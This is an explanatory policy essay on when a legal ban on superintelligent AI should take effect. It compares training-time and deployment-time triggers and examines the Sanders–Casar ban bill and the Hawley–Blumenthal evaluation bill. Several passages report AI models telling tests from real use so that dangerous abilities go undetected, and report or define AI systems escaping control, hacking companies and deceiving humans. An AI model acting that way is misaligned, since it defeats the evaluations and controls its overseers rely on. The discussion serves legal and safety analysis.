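# When a Ban on Superintelligent AI Should Take Effect: Training-Time and Deployment-Time Triggers

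## The stages of a model's life and what a legal trigger is

Superintelligence commonly means an AI system that surpasses humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Leading AI companies aim to build one eventually, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues noted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Some legislators and campaigners want the law to forbid it. Their proposals differ on how to define superintelligence and when the ban should take effect. Depending on the proposal, the ban would start to apply before anyone trains the system, during training, when the developer's own staff start to use it, or when outsiders get access.

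A trigger is the event that makes a legal duty or prohibition apply. Its timing matters because staff can use a model, thieves can steal it and it can cause harm before its developer releases it, but nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do. Where a drafter can sensibly put a trigger depends on how developers build these systems, which takes months and does not divide neatly into steps.

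### From pre-training to release

A general-purpose AI model like those behind ChatGPT consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A training run is the computation that sets or changes the weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

The first large run is pre-training. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, single arithmetic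 operations by a computer. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure used in European law, would take 10,000 such chips a little over five weeks.

Developers save copies of the weights during a training run. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a model that someone can test or use, and the version that reaches customers may be a checkpoint from partway through the run. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two programming models whose shipped versions came from steps 690 and 590 of their runs. Every checkpoint in those runs passed at least 14 of the 19 items on a quick test, but scores rose and fell between nearby checkpoints, and the engineers searched for the best one.

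The next stage, post-training, includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training has usually needed far less computation than pre-training, but it can produce much of a model's ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during use, and less from making models larger.

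A base model's scores can mislead about how capable it will be after post-training. In *No Second Run* (2026), which tracks checkpoints through pre-training, the raw model's average score fell from 61.41 to 60.76 between checkpoints, while the average after a small amount of fine-tuning rose from 66.22 to 66.83. These changes of under a point are too small to demonstrate hidden capabilities, but they show that the two measures can move in opposite directions, which makes it harder to judge a model before post-training.

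Developers typically alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specification. Capability tests measure what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected.

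The developer then connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, filters for harmful content, web access, and tools for operating a computer. These additions can extend what the system does without changing the model's weights, so a rule that applies only to training will not cover them.

Internal use, which many sources call internal deployment, means that only a model's developer uses it. Staff often work with a less restricted version than the one customers later get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models that companies build to comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. People outside the companies know little about this internal use.

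External release means giving anyone outside the developer access, whether by sale, through an online service or by publishing the weights. It often happens in steps. OpenAI released a programming model to paying ChatGPT customers, promised access for other companies' software later, and set up a pilot scheme through which security researchers could apply for fuller use of the model's hacking-related abilities (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, 2026). Unlike the other forms of release, publishing the weights cannot be undone. Developers keep changing models after release, often by further fine-tuning.

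### Where the stages overlap

The order above is a simplification. OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. Internal use therefore began before training had finished, and it fed back into the training. The stages clearly overlapped, but the size of the effect is hard to judge because OpenAI had a product to sell and did not say when this use began.

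Kwon and Casper argue that a model may move gradually from experiment to everyday reliance, with no single moment that clearly counts as deployment. This makes a law triggered by deployment difficult to apply. Their example is a developer that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily through February while connecting it to new tools. By March, the system may be substantially more capable than the version the developer assessed, even though no individual change looked important.

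One remedy is to define the model broadly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, treat a model's life as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, excluding small experimental runs beforehand. Anything the developer does to the model after that, before or after release, is part of the same model's life. This prevents a developer from claiming that every checkpoint is a new model, but it doesn't settle when in the model's life a given duty should apply.

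### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger needs a condition, a time when someone tests it, a person who must know that the model meets it, and a consequence. The AI Act's notice rule has all four, and the European Commission sets them out clearly.

The condition is that the computation used in training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that figure the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The moment is earlier than one might expect. The duty arises when the model crosses the line or when the developer comes to know that it will, and since developers reserve computing capacity in advance, the Commission wants them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. The person who must know is the developer. The consequence is notice to the Commission within two weeks, along with membership of a class of models that carry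 further duties, such as testing and protection against theft. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. (The guidelines do not bind developers; only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.)

Crossing this threshold does not oblige anyone to stop training. Nor does it settle whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases, which lawyers dispute. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) separates that dispute from the question of when duties apply, and explains that the developer of a covered model can owe duties during development, before release. A law's duties may therefore apply at a different stage from the event that brings a model under the law.

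Each part can be badly drafted. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding to release a model or to use it "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the statute does not define "extensively". The condition is therefore vague, and so is the moment when it is met. Knowledge is a different problem, because a regulator who wants to ask about an unreleased model must first learn that it exists, and the developer holds the facts that would bring the model under the regulator's authority.

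The trigger's consequence matters most for a ban. A reporting duty lets the work continue but requires the developer to disclose information, as SB 53 does with its quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. A permit requirement stops the developer from proceeding until an authority agrees, and a prohibition makes the work unlawful. Once a training run has begun, the law can order the developer to halt it, which freezes the model as it stands, or to delete the weights. A deletion order achieves little unless it also covers saved checkpoints.

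One statute may combine several of these. A California Assembly analysis recounts that SB 1047, an earlier bill vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom, would have required safety protocols before training and risk assessments before release, and would have forbidden releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. By contrast, the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar noncompliant developers only from deploying an advanced system, and it defines "deploy" narrowly, as giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bar would not apply to a system that never leaves the company.

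### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

The two main kinds of condition are compute thresholds, which apply a rule to any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP, and capability thresholds, which apply a rule to any model whose measured or judged ability exceeds a set level. Regulators have mostly used compute thresholds, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ FLOP in the now-revoked US Executive Order 14110. Developers have mostly used capability thresholds in their voluntary safety policies (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026).

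Counting FLOP has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the figure before training, an outside party such as the data centre's owner can check it, and the calculation is easy. Heim and Koessler recommend using it as a first filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny, then using capability tests to help decide what the developer must do. They do not think a FLOP count alone should determine the final measures, because computation is a crude proxy for ability and a cruder one for danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise gives compute and capability thresholds different functions and says neither can replace the other.

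Even counting training computation requires a choice about which stages to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. The AI Act's preamble counts post-training as well. Heim and Koessler's case for excluding it was already in tension with an estimate they cite, that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. Excluding it looks harder to defend now, because their figures date from 2024, before reinforcement learning became as important as it is today.

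Capability thresholds, by contrast, address what people worry about, but they can't be applied until there is a model to test, and deciding whether a model has crossed one often takes judgement. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT‑5.3‑Codex "High" for cybersecurity under its own policy as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish.

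A ban on superintelligence depends on a capability condition, because superintelligence is defined by what a system can do. A FLOP threshold is only a proxy for capability, and nobody knows which threshold would be right. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that, for compute limits in general, a limit set above the largest existing training runs covers models whose new abilities are difficult to predict, while one set below them is the most cautious option but may burden developers unnecessarily. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because better data and more efficient algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation.

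### An example model

In a hypothetical example, a developer starts pre-training a model at the beginning of January, saves a checkpoint at the end of every month and starts post-training in April. It gives staff access in June and releases the model to the public in September.

| Possible trigger | Date for the example model | What exists by then |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute exceeds a threshold | December, before the run | A plan and reserved chips |
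| Pre-training starts | Start of January | No trained weights |
| Compute actually used crosses a threshold | Mid-February, if pre-training uses twice the threshold at a steady pace until the end of March | A partly trained model and one saved checkpoint |
| A checkpoint exceeds a capability threshold | End of January at the earliest, then any month-end | A partly trained model; from April, a partly post-trained one |
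| First internal use | June | A model at work inside the company |
| External release | September | A model with outside users |

Some of these dates depend on how the rule is drafted. If staff used an April checkpoint to debug the rest of the training, as OpenAI's staff did with one of their own checkpoints, a rule on first internal use would apply in April unless it exempted research. If the developer let a few partner companies try the model in August, a rule that counts any third-party access as release would apply in August. The three months between staff access and release are an assumption, since real intervals vary.

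A ban could take effect at four main points in a model's life. Before training, it could limit planned compute or require notice or a permit, which would be in December for the example model. During training, it could require tests of checkpoints from the end of January, with a power to halt the run. A ban triggered by first internal use would apply in June, and one triggered by external release would apply in September. Some proposals simply forbid "developing" superintelligence, and when they would take effect depends on how that word is interpreted.

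## Banning the system itself: laws that forbid "developing" superintelligence

A ban can name the forbidden system and prohibit anyone from developing it. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, takes this approach. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports doing so. Senate Legislative Counsel (2026), the office that drafts bills for US senators, quoted this call in a March 2026 draft of a bill to halt new data centres. Unlike a short appeal, a statute has to define superintelligence and specify when someone has begun to develop it.

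A law can ban superintelligence itself or restrict what is needed to build it. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argue for treating the two differently. They define superintelligent systems as those powerful enough to outcompete humanity, and precursors as everything critical to building them, including chips, training techniques and the AI systems now in use. They want each country to ban superintelligence on its own, because an uncontrollable system threatens the state that hosts it as much as anyone else. They would regulate precursors only through international agreements that start once enough countries have joined. They reason that armies, biologists and programmers already depend on precursors, so a country that gave them up alone would fall behind its rivals.

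They also argue that a ban on one ingredient leaves other routes to superintelligence open. Training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000, and an equivalent model now costs about $73. A company that could not build data centres could therefore spend the money on better algorithms or build abroad. A ban on the system itself covers every route, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

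### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most developed proposal of this kind on 3 September 2026. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited recent cases in which systems built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped control and hacked other companies. It also noted that all three companies had once promised to stop or pause development if they could not proceed safely. The sponsors presented their bill as a way to hold the companies to that promise. The full text was not yet public, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, but a one-page summary was.

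*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as either of two kinds of system. The first "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second is able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The Act would ban anyone from developing or deploying either kind. A separate pause would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

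People who attempt to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would force them to dissolve permanently (MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

The text has since come out. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493 and Casar in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The definition in the sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower than the summary's. A superintelligence now "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", where the summary had "match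 or exceed" and "a broad range". The release does not include the words "can easily be modified".

The narrowing matters because a ban on systems that match humans across a broad range of tasks might have covered a product already on the market, if OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was right about the company's Astra model. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the Act, and Axios reported that Brockman thought it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that roughly equals human ability.

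But the bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile article by Del Schlangen in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's key terms. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy ("either internally or externally", in Schlangen's paraphrase) a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. ControlAI uses "precursor" for an ingredient, but in the bill it means a trait of a finished or half-finished system. The first trait is the ability to automate AI research and development or to "greatly accelerate" it. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’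 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The pause has a simpler condition, covering any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that was still unreleased. The pause would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

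The bill was still in committee in early November (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). In September it seemed unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but the Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. The sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, and President Trump, who says his government will encourage superintelligence, could veto it. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI).

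### When does "developing" begin?

A law against "developing" superintelligence defines the banned system by what it can do, so the system doesn't exist until it has those abilities. This makes the law less of a rule about training than the word "develop" suggests. The example model from the previous section starts pre-training in January and post-training in April. If post-training lifts it above human performance in most domains in May, the developer breaks the law that month, when it already has the system the law was supposed to prevent. In February, the developer has only a partly trained model with none of the forbidden abilities, and may not expect any.

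If "developing" is read narrowly, a ban on developing superintelligence is in effect a ban on having one. A broad reading would also cover the January work, but nobody could have known before May that this work was "developing" a superintelligence.

The provision for supervised destruction suggests that the sponsors expect some violations to be discovered only after the system exists. Destruction is an effective remedy if the agency finds out quickly and the model is still under control. It is weak against a system that meets the second part of the definition, which by definition could disempower the people who are supposed to delete it. The checkpoint from late April would also have to be destroyed, since it might need only a few more days of training to cross the threshold.

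Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, makes a broader version of this objection in Stress Testing Reality's *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, which criticizes proposals to ban whatever AI "could lead to human extinction". She argues that if a law defines what it forbids only by the catastrophe, it can't operate until the catastrophe has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. She wants the law to name the features that make the catastrophe possible, such as an AI's demonstrated ability to copy itself, deceive people or seize resources. Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses quantities that inspectors can check, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, so they can find a violation before an explosion.

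This argument goes slightly too far when applied to the Act. The Act would forbid a system that could destroy humanity as soon as the system existed, before any catastrophe. Its first limb is about performance, which a developer can test in the ordinary way, and doesn't mention catastrophe. The objection does hold against the second limb, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. The evidence would have to come from lesser abilities, which Hernandez thinks the law should name instead.

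The bill's list of precursor traits does much of what she asks for, but Schlangen argues in Reason that it would also outlaw systems that leading companies have today. He relies on the sponsors' own press release, which says that today's models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. He also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable.

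Schlangen offers this as a reason to reject the bill. Casar might accept the description and draw the opposite conclusion, since he told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Either way, a law that includes these traits would affect present systems too, whereas the appeal of naming superintelligence was that the ban would apply only to a future system. The United States would also be giving up on its own what ControlAI would have countries give up only jointly.

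Precise thresholds also go out of date. One reader replied to Hernandez with a proposal that would ban, among other things, training any model expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Leading models reached that level in 2023.

### Attempts and aims

The most natural legal reply is that the state needn't wait for the finished system, because it can punish attempts, which the Act's summary expressly mentions. Under US criminal law, an attempt generally requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, but not success. A developer that launched a training run to produce a superintelligence could therefore be guilty in January, whatever the model turned out to be able to do.

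This works if the developer has that intention, and some companies have made it easy to allege. Leahy and Alfour point out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all publicly said they are building superintelligence. But a long-term ambition doesn't prove that a particular training run was meant to achieve it, and the companies would presumably stop saying such things once doing so could lead to prison. The word has also become less useful as evidence since September, when Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

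A deeper problem is that attempt liability applies to the wrong people. It covers an amateur who sincerely tries to build a superintelligence with no chance of succeeding, but not a large company that would rather not build one and trains its next model without knowing whether it will be superintelligent. The second case is more worrying because developers can't reliably predict what a training run will produce.

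Lowering the standard to recklessness, as the bill does for some violations, doesn't automatically fix this. Courts usually require intention for an attempt even when recklessness is enough for the completed crime. Congress could get around that by making it an offence to continue a training run while consciously disregarding a substantial risk that it will produce a superintelligence. That offence would apply during the run, but prosecutors would have to prove how large the risk was.

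*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, words the ban differently. It is an illustrative text whose writers stress that they are not policymakers. In Article I, each state promises not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence "by any means". The word "seek" makes the duty apply before any such system exists. But seeking, like attempting, depends on purpose, so a state could always claim to be seeking something more modest.

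Article I of the draft treaty also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", as the treaty describes them, on the grounds that nobody knows when further progress would produce a superintelligence. Under Article II, if a developer trains a model without authorisation and above the treaty's computing limits, the parties presume that it is trying to create superintelligence, so they don't have to prove its intent.

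That solves the problem between states, but it would not work in an American criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove intent and a judge can't instruct the jury to presume it. A domestic law could reach the same result by making the unauthorised run itself the crime. But then the computing limit would define the offence, and the words "seek to develop" would add little.

The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" also makes the ban take effect earlier. It would cover a model that needs only a little more work to gain a forbidden ability, such as a base model that would gain it after a short round of fine-tuning. This closes a loophole in which a company leaves the final step to a customer. For the example model, it might move the violation from May to the end of March, when pre-training finishes. It wouldn't move it back to mid-February, because a model that still needs half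 of its pre-training can't easily be modified to exhibit a forbidden ability. "Easily" is also unclear, because six weeks of post-training on thousands of chips is routine for a large laboratory but impossible for almost everyone else. And usually the way to find out whether a modification would work is to make it, so applying the phrase requires the kind of testing that a later section discusses.

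The pause avoids these difficulties. If it were in force in January, the example developer could not lawfully start a run above 10²⁵ operations, whatever it hoped the model would become. But the pause is a temporary limit on computing. While it lasted, the Act would rely mainly on it for prevention, with the ban on superintelligence as a backstop. Once it ended, prevention during training would depend on the charters, the department's rules and the list of precursor traits.

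### A prosecution halfway through a run

Suppose prosecutors investigate the example developer in mid-February, when pre-training is half done and one checkpoint has been saved. They can't charge the completed offence of developing a superintelligence, since the checkpoint isn't one. To charge an attempt, they would have to show that the run was meant to produce one, and they would look for evidence in planning documents. A plan that set "better than experts at most tasks" as the target for this model would be very strong evidence of that purpose. An internal forecast of a 10% chance of that result would not be enough, because knowing that something might happen is different from trying to make it happen.

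A charge based on a precursor trait is more promising. Prosecutors would need to show that the checkpoint, or another model the developer possesses, has a listed trait. They would also need to show recklessness, which in criminal law generally means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Test results, staff warnings and forecasts from earlier models would all help. However, the charge could discourage testing, because a developer that runs fewer tests has less evidence of risk to disregard. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only when the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. A legal duty to test would address this problem more reliably.

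Hernandez would avoid questions about state of mind through strict liability, which requires proof only that the prohibited act or result occurred. Her precedents are mostly civil: fines under European data protection law and compensation for defective products. She also cites US export controls, under which the government can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but prison requires a wilful violation. Strict liability is hard to combine with twenty-year sentences. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required proof that a gun owner knew his rifle had the features that made it an illegal machine gun, partly because the crime carried up to ten years in prison. A court would probably require similar proof that a developer knew its model had the illegal features.

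Vagueness is another problem. The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids and to limit arbitrary enforcement. In "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", the humans might be average adults or the best specialists, and whether a system meets the definition depends on how finely the domains are divided. The phrase "could lead to" is even vaguer if the six listed traits are only examples, because almost any improvement in an AI system could eventually lead to superintelligence.

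The closest warning is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause on crimes that involve "a serious potential risk of physical injury", in part because judges couldn't tell how much risk was enough. The Court also said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. This distinction helps the Act somewhat, since a jury would judge a particular model and its test results. It helps least in mid-February, when the jury would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

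One of Hernandez's readers, who works in Tokyo, defends vague rules with the example of Japan's tax authority, which deliberately keeps its rules ambiguous and punishes companies that obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. It also publishes answers to companies' questions and stands by those answers unless someone exploits them in bad faith. An AI regulator could work this way when it grants charters or orders a company to disable a system. According to Tom's Guide, the Act would give the new department the power to issue such orders. Hernandez thinks ambiguity mainly benefits companies with good lawyers, and that society can't tolerate a ban that companies avoid 80% of the time. She is probably right about criminal courts, because judges there tend to resolve serious doubts about a statute's meaning in the defendant's favour.

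The department could reduce the doubt by issuing a list of tests and the scores that count as exceeding human performance. Developers would then know in advance what the law forbids, and a prosecutor would have a specific fact to prove. The list would need constant revision, and whoever wrote it would in practice decide which systems the ban covers.

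## Acting at external release: the case for a deployment trigger

A ban that takes effect at external release forbids developers to give outsiders access to a superintelligent system but does not restrict training or internal use. It is much narrower than a ban on development and avoids many of the difficulties described in the previous section. Prosecutors don't have to argue about what a half-trained model will become, because a developer doesn't violate the ban until it releases the finished model.

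Release is hard to hide. A model on sale has customers, reviewers and competitors, and Kwon and Casper point out that they give regulators information whether or not the developer cooperates. A prosecutor would need to show that outsiders had access to the system and that it met the legal definition of superintelligence, but not what the developer hoped to build.

The second of these facts is easier to establish at release than earlier. Post-training is over, so testers no longer have to estimate how much ability it will add, and they can examine the model with the tools and filters that customers will use. They also have a fixed version to test, because customers want stable products, so a test result from August is still roughly accurate for the model sold in September.

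Many of the foreseeable harms also come from outsiders. A company knows who its employees are and can dismiss them, but release opens the model to strangers, some of whom will want help with weapons or computer crime. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reports that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its public release, despite thorough testing. The article treats this as evidence against relying on pre-release tests, but it is weaker evidence against a ban on superintelligence, because such a ban depends on what the system can do and would apply even if the safeguards worked perfectly.

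A release rule also spares legislators from deciding which research to allow. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn line between research and regulated use could discourage useful experiments. A House draft from June 2026 would take a similar approach to state law, barring states from regulating the development of frontier models but letting them regulate models after deployment, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Supporters could add that scientists are unlikely to agree on how to build superintelligence safely without studying increasingly capable systems. Opponents reply that a superintelligence is dangerous in the laboratory too, so free research is an advantage only if developers can contain what they study.

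### AI as a product

Governments have long kept dangerous products off the market. An American drug company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and a new airliner needs a certificate from the aviation regulator before it carries passengers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said of AI at a Senate hearing in September 2026, "At the end of the day, they're a product," according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He was arguing that companies should be liable for the damage their AI agents cause. Liability works badly for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue, which is a reason to require approval before sale for the most dangerous products.

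The drug comparison doesn't entirely favour a release trigger. Kwon and Casper note that companies must send the regulator their trial plans before and during testing, well before a drug reaches the market. A supporter could answer that this early supervision mainly protects the patients in the trial, who are outsiders, and that chemists can make and study new compounds with far less oversight. The equivalent AI rule would cover pilot schemes with partner companies. This answer works as long as a model in the laboratory resembles a compound in a flask, but unlike a compound, a model can write software and run experiments for the company that made it.

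The best argument for a release trigger is probably that it would influence developers long before release. Training is expensive, and investors expect to recover the money from sales. If the law forbids selling a superintelligence, a company has less reason to train one. Hawley similarly predicted that liability would make companies "pay a little bit more attention to the development and training" of their models. Breaking the rule would also be a poor business decision, because selling a banned system to the public leaves evidence such as advertising, contracts and payments, and corporate customers would not want to depend on a product that a court could switch off.

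How much a deployment trigger deters companies depends on how much of a model's value comes from release. Kwon and Casper think companies have strong incentives to keep their most capable systems for themselves, because automating scarce expertise gives them an advantage over competitors. A superintelligence could by definition do nearly all cognitive work, so it is the system a company would gain most from using privately. The deterrent is therefore likely to be strong for an ordinary chatbot but weaker for a superintelligence.

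### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the leading American bill with a release trigger, on 29 September 2025. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), covers any "advanced" AI system, meaning one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by resolution, so the threshold is slow to update as algorithms improve.

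The Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days and require developers of advanced systems to take part. On request, a developer would have to hand over the system's code, training data, weights, interface and details of how it was built. The programme would offer classified tests for risks such as loss of control and deception, including attacks by teams as skilled as serious criminals or spies. Nobody could "deploy" an advanced system without meeting these duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

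To deploy is to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access" to the system "outside the custody of the developer", and the definition expressly includes open-source release. A company could argue that an online chatbot never leaves its custody, because the weights stay on its servers. A court would probably reject this argument, since accepting it would exempt the most common form of release, but the drafters could remove the doubt by referring to access for any third party, as state laws in California and New York do.

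The bill would require developers to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, but it attaches no consequence to the results. A developer that gives the Secretary everything he requests may release a model even if every test result was alarming. Press coverage, such as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, can describe the testing requirement accurately and still give the impression that models must pass. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post about the bill, observes that the department would get no power to regulate these systems, although it considers the duty to provide information, backed by fines, "a de facto regulatory scheme".

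The Act also does not ban superintelligence. Its definition of the term is stricter than the one in the Sanders–Casar summary. A system must have, or be easily modifiable to have, all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, and it may be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The definition applies only to the programme's research. The Secretary must develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". A wider plan for federal oversight is due within 360 days, with yearly updates, and the programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

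To turn this into a ban on releasing superintelligence, Congress would have to make the right to deploy depend on the test results. Senate negotiators discussed something close to this in September 2026. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reported that they were considering letting the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, with companies able to challenge the block in federal court. President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

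S. 2938 has made little progress either. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and that was still the latest action listed in mid-2026 (Legisletter, *S. 2938*). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (letter obtained by Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). After the November elections, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new Democratic majority's plans for AI were still unclear. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, S. 2938 will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January.

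### How a developer could avoid the deployment ban for years

Suppose S. 2938 is law and the example developer decides never to release its model. In January the developer starts a training run that will use 2 × 10²⁶ operations. By mid-February the run has passed the threshold, but nobody outside the company has access to the model, so the developer has not deployed it.

In June the staff start using the finished model. They choose a version with few safeguards, connect it to the company's code and let it launch training runs of its own. The model is in the developer's custody throughout.

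The following year the company begins to earn money from the model without giving customers access to it, perhaps by selling software the model wrote or licensing chemical designs it produced. The Act's definition refers to access to the system, so selling the output doesn't appear to count.

The company could even launch a public product by training a small model on the large one's answers. This technique, called distillation, passes on some of the large model's ability at much lower cost. If training the small model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it would not be an "advanced" system, and the company could sell it freely. S. 2938 does not specify whether the large model's training counts towards the small one's total. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with the same threshold, is more explicit. Its total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning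 or "other substantial modification" of an earlier model. Even this wording doesn't clearly cover a new model that only learned from an older one's output.

Meanwhile, the staff use the large model to help build its successor, which they also keep private. By the third or fourth year, the company might have a superintelligence without ever breaching the deployment ban.

### Whether the duty to participate closes the gap

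A defender of the Act can reply that it contains a duty to participate as well as a deployment ban. The duty applies to every "covered" developer, a term that includes anyone who takes "steps to initiate a training run". The example developer would therefore owe the duty in January. Kwon and Casper write in their summary table that enforcement applies only when a company releases a system externally, but this is a mistake, because the penalty clause also covers failure to participate. If the department asked for information on 1 January and the company refused until 1 September, the minimum fine would be $243 million.

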